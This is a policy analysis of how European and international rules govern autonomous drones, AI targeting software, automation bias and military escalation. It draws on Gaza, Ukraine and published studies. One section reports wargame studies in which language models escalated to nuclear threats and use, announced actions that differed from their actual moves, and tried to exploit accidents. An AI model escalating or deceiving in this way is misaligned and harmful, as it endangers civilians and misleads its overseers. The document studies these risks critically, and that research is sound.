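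The duty to cancel is particularly hard to meet with weapons that operate without contact with an operator, because nobody can see civilians arrive and stop the attack. A commander can compensate by shortening the mission, choosing an area where civilians are unlikely to appear, or setting the munition to break off when the scene changes. The Bundestag's researchers accept that people can make some of these judgements in advance, but they see ethical and legal concerns about decisions that have to be made on the spot. In their view, autonomous weapons reach their limits when legal assessments are complex.

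### Why AI strains the review

Reviewers could traditionally treat a weapon's properties as fairly stable, since a shell has roughly the same blast radius in every country. But the reliability of recognition software depends on the scene it analyses, including how many civilians are present.

If software correctly detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, then in a remote area with 20 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles it would flag, on average, 19 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles. Near a city with 20 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the same error rates would lead it to flag an average of 19 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it identified as tanks would be civilian. In practice, the error rates would probably change too, because the city contains types of vehicle and backgrounds that the training data lacked.

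A single accuracy figure or hit rate is therefore not enough for a weapons review. The Bundeswehr apparently expects at least 25% of its new loitering munitions to hit their targets in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), a report on the first live-strike tests. A low hit rate does not make a weapon unlawful, since an enemy may jam or shoot down many drones. The reviewer has to ask what happens to the munitions that miss, because one that picks a different vehicle raises far more concerns than one that crashes in a field with its warhead disarmed.

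Updates are another difficulty, because after enough of them the weapon soldiers use is no longer the one lawyers reviewed. The BMVg wants to adapt weapons frequently to new battlefield requirements and to be able to retrain AI models and install the new versions during a mission. This makes military sense, because an enemy can change its camouflage within days. But a model retrained to recognise new camouflage may also become worse at recognising ambulances.

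German policy requires a new validation after retraining and a new conformity check after substantial changes. These checks are useful, but they are not weapons reviews. France has a more direct rule, which according to its Defence Ethics Committee requires the state to repeat its legal review if an innovation changes the weapon's functions in a way that could call the earlier legal opinion into question. Someone still has to decide whether a change meets that test, and the engineers who prepare an update may not recognise its legal importance.

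It is also unclear whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. Such software does no physical damage itself, and a person decides what to do with its output. The French committee left decision-support systems out of its 2021 opinion, and in 2025 it held that AI is not a weapon in itself. A ministry could conclude that Article 36 does not apply to a targeting program, even if the program influences far more attacks than any single missile.

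The wording of Article 36 supports a broader view, because it covers a new "means or method of warfare" as well as a weapon. An army has arguably adopted a new method if it used to choose five targets a day through discussion among analysts and now chooses a hundred from a list that software produces. Spare-parts software would remain outside Article 36 on this view, because it does not affect whom or what the army attacks.

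The French committee moved in this direction in 2025. In 2021, it had stressed the importance of a full legal review when developers add decision-making autonomy to a lethal weapon. It now recommends one whenever AI becomes part of "a system used by the armed forces", especially if the AI is used to identify or classify targets or to open fire. This change matters more in practice than the statement that AI is not a weapon, because if the ministry follows the advice, a targeting program would be reviewed even if it never controls a weapon.

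### How reviewers could keep up

The most practical remedy is to approve a weapon for particular uses rather than in general. The French committee wants every military AI system to have clearly defined uses, and wants engineers to test it for those uses and repeat the checks as the system or its use changes. A reviewer could then limit the approval to a specific version of the software, certain types of target and certain terrain. A commander who wanted to go beyond those limits would have to ask for a new review.

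Updates need a quicker procedure. The reviewers of a munition could approve a fixed set of tests together with the weapon, including images of ambulances, school buses and surrendering soldiers. Engineers would run the tests after every update. If the results stayed within agreed limits, the update could go ahead. Otherwise, or if the update added a new kind of target, the lawyers would have to review it again. Germany already has some of the necessary tools. Its defence ministry (BMVg) requires separate test data and "zero-failure" tests, which high-risk AI systems must pass as a minimum.

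Developers who know the tests may adapt the software to them, and a model can pass every test and still fail in a new town. Reviewers would need to replace some of the test images regularly and compare the results with the model's performance in combat. The French committee recommended passing operational experience on to the legal authorities as well as to engineers. This seems essential because an army might otherwise find a pattern of errors without telling the people who approved the weapon.

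Lawyers should also be involved earlier. The committee suggested analysing the risks of autonomy from the moment the armed forces specify what they need. Requiring a reliable way to cancel an attack is easy at that stage. Once a company has delivered thousands of munitions without one, a reviewer who insists on one faces much more pressure to give in.

Publishing a short summary of each review would help outsiders judge whether the review procedure works. A ministry could state the weapon's general purpose, the questions its reviewers considered and any limits they imposed, without revealing how to deceive the weapon's sensors. Governments that buy the same product could also share fuller results confidentially. Each would still be responsible for its own review, but a small country would not have to repeat every test.

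### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law is sufficient can argue that it covers every new weapon. The law also applies to the result of an attack, so new methods of controlling weapons do not make it obsolete. A treaty that required a person to approve every shot would rule out ship defences that are too fast for a person to operate, even where no civilians are nearby.

The Bundestag's researchers broadly support this view. As Wiegold quotes them, how much human intervention is needed depends mainly on the state of technology and the performance of the particular weapon. The law does not specify which decisions a person must take part in. A weapon can operate without continuous supervision if its options are limited in time and space, events in the area are sufficiently predictable, and people can establish in advance that it is sufficiently likely to comply with the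 law.

Critics can use the same conclusion to argue for new rules. Each ministry would decide for itself, usually in secret, what "sufficient probability" means, so one could settle on 90% and another on 99.9%. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, argues that the content of human control still needs to be defined more precisely and that Germany should therefore push hard for international regulation.

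The critics have the better argument on procedure, although existing law already contains most of the necessary principles. It prohibits munitions that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify how many tests a state must run to check this, who should see the results or which software updates require a new review. Governments could agree on these requirements without settling the dispute over a ban. They could start by accepting that targeting software needs a weapons review, which would not require amending Article 36.

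## How far the rules cover autonomous targeting and targeting software

An autonomous drone must pass a weapons review, but software that recommends targets may not have to. The other rules also treat the two differently, and how far they apply depends largely on how an army acquires the drone or software.

For example, an operator might fly a small attack drone towards the front by video. If jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre, before the operator has chosen a target, the drone searches an area that its commander set in advance and attacks the first object its software labels as an enemy armoured vehicle. The drone is an autonomous weapon from the moment it loses the link.

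A headquarters might use a decision-support system that combines drone footage, intercepted messages and phone locations, and ranks people and buildings by how likely they are to be military targets. An officer approves or rejects each proposed target.

An army could help develop either system with an EU grant, buy it at home with national money, or import it from the United States or Israel.

### From the first design to the attack

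| Step | Route | Attack drone | Targeting software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | All | Excluded | Excluded, unless someone also uses it for a civilian purpose | Nobody |
| EDF exclusion of autonomous weapons | EU grant | Ineligible only if the Commission adopts two strict readings | Hardly applies, since the software is not a weapon | Commission |
| EDF ethics review | EU grant | Companies must justify the autonomous mode | Companies must explain how people keep control | Commission and outside experts |
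| Export licence | Import | Needed | Needed if the seller's country controls such software | American or Israeli authorities |
| Weapons review | All | Required | Disputed | The buying state |
| National doctrine and NATO principles | All | Acceptable in France and Germany within set limits | Acceptable if a person decides | The ministry |
| Law of armed conflict | All | The commander judges before launch | The officer judges each target | Commanders, and courts afterwards |

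The AI Act's military exclusion matters more for the software than for the drone, because the Act has rules for this kind of human approval. Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk civilian systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. The EU has postponed these duties, but even when they apply, no equivalent will protect a person whom an army's software has marked for attack.

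If the companies had an EU grant, the Commission could ask them to change the design, for example to display the evidence behind each ranking. It has no say in how long officers look at that evidence in a war.

If a ministry buys the drone domestically, the weapons review is the first legal check. French and German policy would allow the drone because people set its area and target type. The drone would not meet the non-binding conditions that the Bundestag's researchers described for weapons that lose contact, because no person has identified the specific vehicle beforehand.

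Imports are the least regulated route at EU level. The Common Position on arms exports covers only what member states sell. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not oblige either of them to review the weapons it sells. The European buyer must review them, using whatever test data the seller agrees to share. If targeting software was trained on data from Gaza, its error rate there would be a poor guide to its performance in Lithuania. A ministry seeking an EU loan might face a further obstacle, since AI World's *Military AI and governance* (2026) mentions a 65% "buy-European" clause in the new defence programmes. That clause concerns a product's origin and does not regulate how it selects targets.

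The route no longer matters by the time of an attack. In principle, people control the targeting software more closely than the drone, because an officer decides on every target the software recommends. But none of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for that decision or requires the army to measure how often officers catch a mistake.

### How people respond to a machine's recommendation

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of the images. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

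When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. Those who considered the robot intelligent deferred to it more often. But deferring was fairly reasonable, because participants could not check their answers and were unsure of them. The image reappeared without its symbol, and on average they rated their confidence in their first answers at only 55 out of 100. The researchers stress that the task does not model real military procedure.

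Future officers did much better when they could check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell whether an aircraft was friendly by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could change their answer.

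In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed the advice to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that people distrust machines far more often than they trust them blindly. That figure is doubtful because it probably includes people who kept an answer the AI had agreed with. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which they received any AI advice.

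The cadets' result is encouraging, but cadets are not experienced officers, and the comparison group took the test three years earlier, in 2022. The experiment also didn't measure what people miss when software gives no alert. This matters for a ranking system because an officer may never look at the buildings near the bottom of the list, even if one of them holds a real threat.

Another difference is that participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they received the machine's, whereas an officer using the hypothetical software starts from a ranked list. That officer has no earlier judgement to defend, so the recommendation may well have more influence. An army could test this by asking some officers to assess the evidence before they see the score.

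Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users are less likely to notice the ones that remain.

Training may help if it goes far enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that overreliance on AI was greatest among people who knew a little about it. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. The May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons would have told states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, without specifying how.

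Proportionality judgements are even more open to influence than recognition, because there is no correct answer to check them against. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 30 cadets (about 48%) changed their choice. Of those, 28 changed it again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians.

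The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect, so the cadets were not especially deferential to machines. Some cadets may also have changed their minds only because the researchers asked them again, since the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. Still, software can attach an estimate of civilian deaths to hundreds of attacks a day, compared with the few that a human adviser can comment on.

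### What is known about Gaza

The most disputed evidence from a real war concerns Lavender, one of several digital tools used in Gaza that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army used the tool to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected fighters. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers.

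The claim that officers reviewed each target for 20 seconds comes from one officer, who, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), describes personally spending "about '20 seconds'" on each target, just to make sure it was male. Later accounts have generalized the figure. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026), an article for the think tank Carnegie, gives 20 seconds as the average for human analysts. Nobody outside the army can tell how typical the officer's habit was.

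A second figure, an error rate of about 10%, also comes from Abraham. It covers what the army itself regarded as errors in identifying suspects. cep quotes the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey making a broader claim, that only around 90% of the targets were legitimate. Bombing a fighter's family home may be disproportionate even if Lavender identified the fighter correctly, so the share of unlawful attacks could be higher than the error rate. It could also be lower if analysts rejected many of the wrong names.

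The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denies using AI to identify fighters. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, an officer must sign off on any recommendation, and the military believes its tools have reduced harm to civilians. Based on that investigation, Kahn and colleagues say the account of decisions made within seconds is probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

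But The Conversation reports that another Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

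Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts partly compatible, since both involve a tool that gathers data and a person who approves the target. The sides disagree about whether anyone does a proper second analysis in between. A European army could adopt the Israeli directive word for word and face the same doubt. To resolve it, the army would need records of how long each review took, what evidence the officer opened and how many recommendations officers rejected. It could also insert a few recommendations it knew to be wrong into training exercises and count how many its officers approved.

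More human control would not necessarily have meant fewer deaths in Gaza. The experts in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* emphasise the decisions people made about how to use the machine. If commanders knowingly accept a 10% error rate and high civilian casualties, they are in control in an important sense. The law on proportionality and precaution should restrain them, and spending longer reviewing the machine's output is no substitute for it.

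The evidence from the war in Iran is even weaker. cep considers it increasingly certain that Claude, running within Maven, identified an Iranian school as a target for an American strike. It cites a Substack essay and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that something other than AI was to blame.

### What AI guidance does in Ukraine

Much of the evidence on drones comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar for CSIS, an American think tank. The study is the source of a widely quoted claim that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

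Bondar says interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that these numbers were correct. She gives no count of flights and no comparison under equal conditions, and some of the companies sell the technology. AI World later attributed the figures to "Ukrainian datasets" as well as interviews, which makes them sound firmer than they are. The improvement also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed in 10–15% of missions, but highly skilled operators reach 30–50%.

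A large improvement is still plausible, because a drone that has locked on to its target no longer needs a radio link. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut these links within about 200–300 metres, where a pilot has to steer most precisely. Locking on from further away avoids this problem, as well as the signal delay of two to three seconds that makes moving targets hard to hit by hand.

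These drones do not choose their own targets, however. With VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, the pilot finds the target on the video feed and activates the lock. The drone then flies to that target even if it loses contact. A module from the company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100, works similarly. The success rates therefore measure how often a drone reaches a target a person chose, within what operators call a "reasonable" radius. They do not measure how often the hypothetical drone would pick the wrong vehicle.

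The Fourth Law is testing automatic targeting, and the maker of another guidance kit, ZIR, wants a drone that can find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. ZIR's software already recognises tanks and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers on both sides can use such vehicles, so recognising a minivan does not establish whether the people inside are soldiers or civilians. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* cites a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard as saying that tracking and guidance in the final approach existed, but full independence did not.

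The number of AI-enhanced drones is growing quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's drone total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, though Ukraine had published no such target.

Cheap modules also complicate weapons reviews. A ministry might review a drone that a pilot steers throughout its flight and later add a module that lets the drone select targets, without recognising that the combination is a new weapon.

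### Must a person be in control at the moment of attack?

One philosophical argument against requiring human control starts from its purpose, which is to protect people from wrongful attack and ensure that someone answers for mistakes. Nobody controls an artillery shell after it leaves the gun, but the attack can still be permissible if the gunner took enough care beforehand. If thorough tests showed that an autonomous drone hit the wrong vehicle less often than a tired pilot with a delayed video feed, requiring the pilot would kill more innocent people. The commander would remain responsible for launching a weapon with a known error rate, as with artillery.

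People add errors of their own. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew disregarded correct information from its combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The comparison with artillery is imperfect because a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, while the drone chooses among vehicles that nobody has looked at. The commander has accepted a rate of error but has made no judgement about the particular vehicle it attacks. No test result would satisfy people who believe that every killing requires such a judgement. But they would also have to object to much ordinary shelling, since gunners often fire at positions without knowing who is inside.

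The philosopher Seumas Miller takes a stricter view than the argument from testing does. According to AI World's summary of his 2025 article, he would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, but might accept some that a person supervises, under restrictive conditions. His prohibition would cover the hypothetical drone as soon as it lost its link.

The argument from testing is reasonable, but it depends on tests that nobody has published for a drone of this kind. It is most convincing for weapons such as ships' missile defences.

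If targeting software is judged by how often attacks go wrong, an officer's approval has value only to the extent that it prevents errors. Reviewers would have to test the officer and the software together, under realistic time pressure, and could not approve the system merely because a person makes the final decision.

### Would strict limits leave European forces exposed?

cep argues that if Western states alone restrict military AI, they will bear the costs without the humanitarian benefits, unless other countries make commitments that can be verified. Csernatoni wants enforceable European limits at every stage from development to export, but accepts that adversaries will use these systems whatever democracies decide.

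The military effect of a limit on autonomy depends on what it requires. If drones had to stay in radio contact until impact, they would fail near Russian jammers, and European forces would lose most of the gain that Ukrainians report. European forces could keep that gain if a person only had to confirm the specific target before the drone continued alone, as in the Ukrainian systems.

The second rule would still put the hypothetical drone at a disadvantage. It would have to turn back or crash if it lost its link before the operator found a target, while a Russian drone might carry on and attack. Better sensors reduce this disadvantage. According to CSIS, recognition software now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, so an operator can often confirm a target from outside the range of a local jammer. The longer range helps less against powerful jammers that cover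 much larger areas.

A strict rule on targeting software slows targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues cite this as evidence of what such systems can do. It also suggests that armies have enough staff to check recommendations more carefully. A European headquarters that added 180 analysts to verify them would still need only about a tenth of the 2003 staff.

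## How far the rules cover escalation

The rules on targeting cover whether an attack is lawful and who chose it, but not how quickly two sides respond to each other. Even a headquarters that checks every recommended target carefully can help turn a border incident into a war, because the other side may mistake a lawful strike for the start of a larger attack.

### How AI could escalate a conflict

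Faster targeting leaves both sides less time to decide. If one army can find and attack a missile launcher within five minutes, its opponent has less than five minutes to choose between moving the launcher, firing it and waiting for better information. In 2025 governments told the UN Secretary-General about their concerns over military AI, including shorter times for targeting decisions, miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Only 31 states sent views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier, so many governments may not have a developed position yet.

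Automated systems can also trigger each other. An army can test its own air defence thoroughly, but not against the enemy's software, which is secret. Two systems that each passed every test may therefore interact in ways nobody has seen before.

A third danger is that software may report an attack that isn't happening, or that the other side may take a machine's error for a deliberate move. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, adds that secrecy and opaque software make it hard to judge what a rival's systems can do, which encourages governments to assume the worst.

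Uncrewed systems make it politically easier to use force, but they could also calm a crisis. A government that loses a drone has no deaths to avenge, so it can more easily let the incident pass.

A language model that summarises a crisis or suggests options might be biased towards the use of force. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders.

### Two automated defences on a border

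Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, share a border. A has an automated air defence, and B patrols its own side with a swarm of armed drones. Both governments have authorised their systems to defend themselves.

| Time | What happens | How the other side's software classes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Jamming pushes one of B's drones two kilometres into A's airspace | An incoming attack |
| 5 seconds | A's air defence shoots the drone down | An attack on the swarm |
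| 15 seconds | The swarm sends two drones to destroy the radar that guided the shot | The start of a larger attack |
| 40 seconds | A launches 30 interceptors, some of them at drones still over B's territory | An air raid |
| 70 seconds | B's air defence fires on the interceptors and on their launch site | An attack on A's territory |

Officers on both sides might read the first full report after three minutes. By then, A's software would have made one clear mistake, classifying a stray drone as an attacker. Everything else would have followed from instructions that each government could justify as self-defence.

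Better recognition software might have prevented this incident. A rule that no system may attack anything across the border without a person's order would have ended the exchange after five seconds, with the loss of one drone. The drawback is that A would have to wait for an officer before it could hit missile launchers just behind the border, though it could still shoot down the missiles automatically over its own territory.

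### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that drew attention to the problem. Rivera and colleagues let language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

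*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model it was an accident.

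At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three higher levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may include games in which a model only threatened strategic strikes, because Payne's scale ranks that threat above the use of tactical weapons. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once.

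No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may escalate in a crisis with an ultimatum.

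Jensen and colleagues ran a larger but less realistic study. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend an action for a real country. The escalation scenarios offered five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 responses.

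No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. France ranked close to Russia. These differences between countries may partly reflect real doctrine, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use.

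The answers were also unstable, with all five runs producing the same one on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The two studies' results on nuclear use differ partly because they count different things. Payne counts whether a model reached a given level of escalation at any point in a game, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so in more than a quarter of such games, if its choices were independent. The rest of the difference probably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's models faced an opponent who retaliated, in a game that always ended with a winner, while the other study's models answered a single question.

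### What this says about real staffs

Neither 2026 study shows how likely a war is, because no army lets a language model decide alone and neither experiment included human players. A real staff would have other intelligence, allies to consult and a government that has to deal with the consequences. A European headquarters might also use different models. Neither study tested a Mistral model, for example, although NATO's Maven can run Mistral's models. Both studies tested ordinary versions of the models, without the documents and instructions that a military system would add.

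The language a model reasons in may also affect its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A staff that works in Polish or French can't assume that results from English prompts hold in that language.

The experiments are more informative about the options a staff might receive. Planners usually prepare several courses of action for a commander to compare. If a model drafts that list and never proposes a concession, the commander may choose freely, but only among options that keep up the pressure. cep worries most about this kind of shared decision, because language models sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong, and people rely on them more under stress.

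As a simple precaution, a ministry could run each crisis prompt many times, with and without a deadline, and show the commander how much the answers vary. It could also require every list of options to include at least one way of backing down.

### What the European rules contain

The EU's funding rules have little to do with these mechanisms. The European Defence Fund's exclusion of autonomous weapons covers strikes against people, not exchanges between machines. The ethics review does examine whether a weapon that protects itself automatically can tell threats from other objects. That check could catch the first error in the hypothetical border scenario, but not the exchange that followed.

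None of NATO's six principles mentions escalation. Governability comes closest, but it covers switching off only systems that behave in unintended ways, and most of the systems on the border did what their designers intended. The European Defence Agency's metrics for delays and errors could help engineers find a dangerous design before an army buys it, if a ministry chooses to use them.

French and German doctrine is more useful, although its main aim is to keep weapons under command. Both countries want a commander to limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration. If B's commander had confined the swarm to B's side of the border, the swarm could not have attacked the radar. However, a commander may set limits that allow retaliation, and neither country's limits on area and duration require a pause after the first exchange.

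Many of these rules, including the Fund's exclusion and German policy, are most lenient towards defensive systems. That is reasonable for protecting civilians, but it makes the rules weaker at preventing escalation, because two defensive systems can start a fight that neither government wants.

International law limits governments to self-defence that is necessary and proportionate. However, they have to apply this limit to fighting that may be over before they hear of it.

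### Human control of nuclear decisions

France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. In 2022, France, the United States and the United Kingdom jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use these weapons. France referred to this commitment again in its report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

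The word "informing" makes the promise broader than a rule that a person must give the final order, because it should also cover the analysis that reaches the president, such as a judgement that a radar signal is an incoming missile. But France has not agreed with other nuclear powers on what "control" or "involvement" means. For example, an officer who passes on a machine's assessment after a brief look is involved in some sense. The Arms Control Association notes that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

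Russia, China, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but no nuclear-armed state supported the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on the subject. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

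In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated the 2022 promise. The objection is weak, since a resolution can demand human control without listing benefits. The resolution's scope may also have mattered, because it covered entire command and communications systems, whereas France's promise covers only actions "critical" to a decision. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a vote in favour would have had little legal effect on France.

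### The REAIM declarations

The declarations that deal with escalation most directly are non-binding. They come from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

The declaration from the second summit, in Seoul (REAIM, 2024), listed an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a "lowering threshold of conflict" among the risks. It also repeated the nuclear promise of 2022 almost word for word. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, again lists escalation but drops the nuclear clause. It goes further on remedies, inviting states to exchange information on their policies and legal reviews, hold joint exercises, visit each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

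RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. Their reluctance explains why the summit did not call for the binding nuclear agreement that an expert commission had recommended. It is a weaker explanation for the loss of the older clause, because the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan had all accepted that clause in Seoul.

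Support has also fallen. More than 50 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the first declaration, and more than 60, including the United States, endorsed the second. At the A Coruña summit, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2026) has since grown to 45 states, but it does not include China, Russia or the United States.

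Of the EU's 27 members, 22 have signed. The other five are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia, so they are among the EU countries most likely to face an incident like the one between A and B. Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, did sign. All five non-signatories co-sponsored the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI, so their decision not to sign does not show that they oppose addressing the subject.

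### Confidence-building measures and unwilling rivals

The exchanges proposed at the Spanish summit are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to understand. Romansky's paper, which SIPRI published for a network of European think tanks, traces such measures to the Cold War, when opposing blocs notified each other of major military activities and let observers attend.

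Romansky distinguishes measures on capabilities, such as data exchange and verification, from measures on behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. AI capabilities are harder to check than missiles, because a satellite can photograph a launcher but not the software that controls it. The paper therefore puts more weight on exchanging information, which can be useful even without verification. It also proposes an international body for audits, explainability standards and model-testing methods. This body would probably start as a source of expertise and would have little power to impose penalties.

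In the border example, these measures would help at different moments. If B had notified A of the patrol, A could have set its air defence to wait longer before firing at a slow drone near the route. A hotline would be too slow for the first 70 seconds, but officers could use it after three minutes to stop the next round. Testing to shared standards might reveal that both systems treat any loss as an attack, but rivals are unlikely to exchange detailed results because these would also show how to deceive a sensor.

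A hotline works only if the other side believes what it is told. In Payne's simulation, models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents because these could make them seem more dangerous to the opponent. A human government might be tempted to do the same. An explanation would be more credible with evidence, such as a stray drone's flight log.

The main objection is that rivals would not take part. Romansky acknowledges that some states refuse to accept limits while others remain free of them. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would be better off if all showed restraint but fears being the only one that does. Recent votes support the objection. Russia and the United States both opposed the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange further talks. The American delegation warned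 of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

This is a good argument against giving up a useful weapon unilaterally, but a much weaker one against a hotline, which takes no weapon from either side and helps both if neither wants a war. Rivals have accepted such measures before, including during the Cold War, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The harder case is a government that benefits from ambiguity. A government that sends drones across a border to see how its neighbour reacts, for example, has no reason to explain them.

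Each European defence ministry can already write some precautions against escalation into its own rules of engagement. It could restrict its automated defences to firing over national territory unless an officer decides otherwise, and require a person to approve any response to the loss of an uncrewed system. A decision under the common foreign and security policy could apply such rules to all 27 EU members.

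## How far the rules cover loss of control

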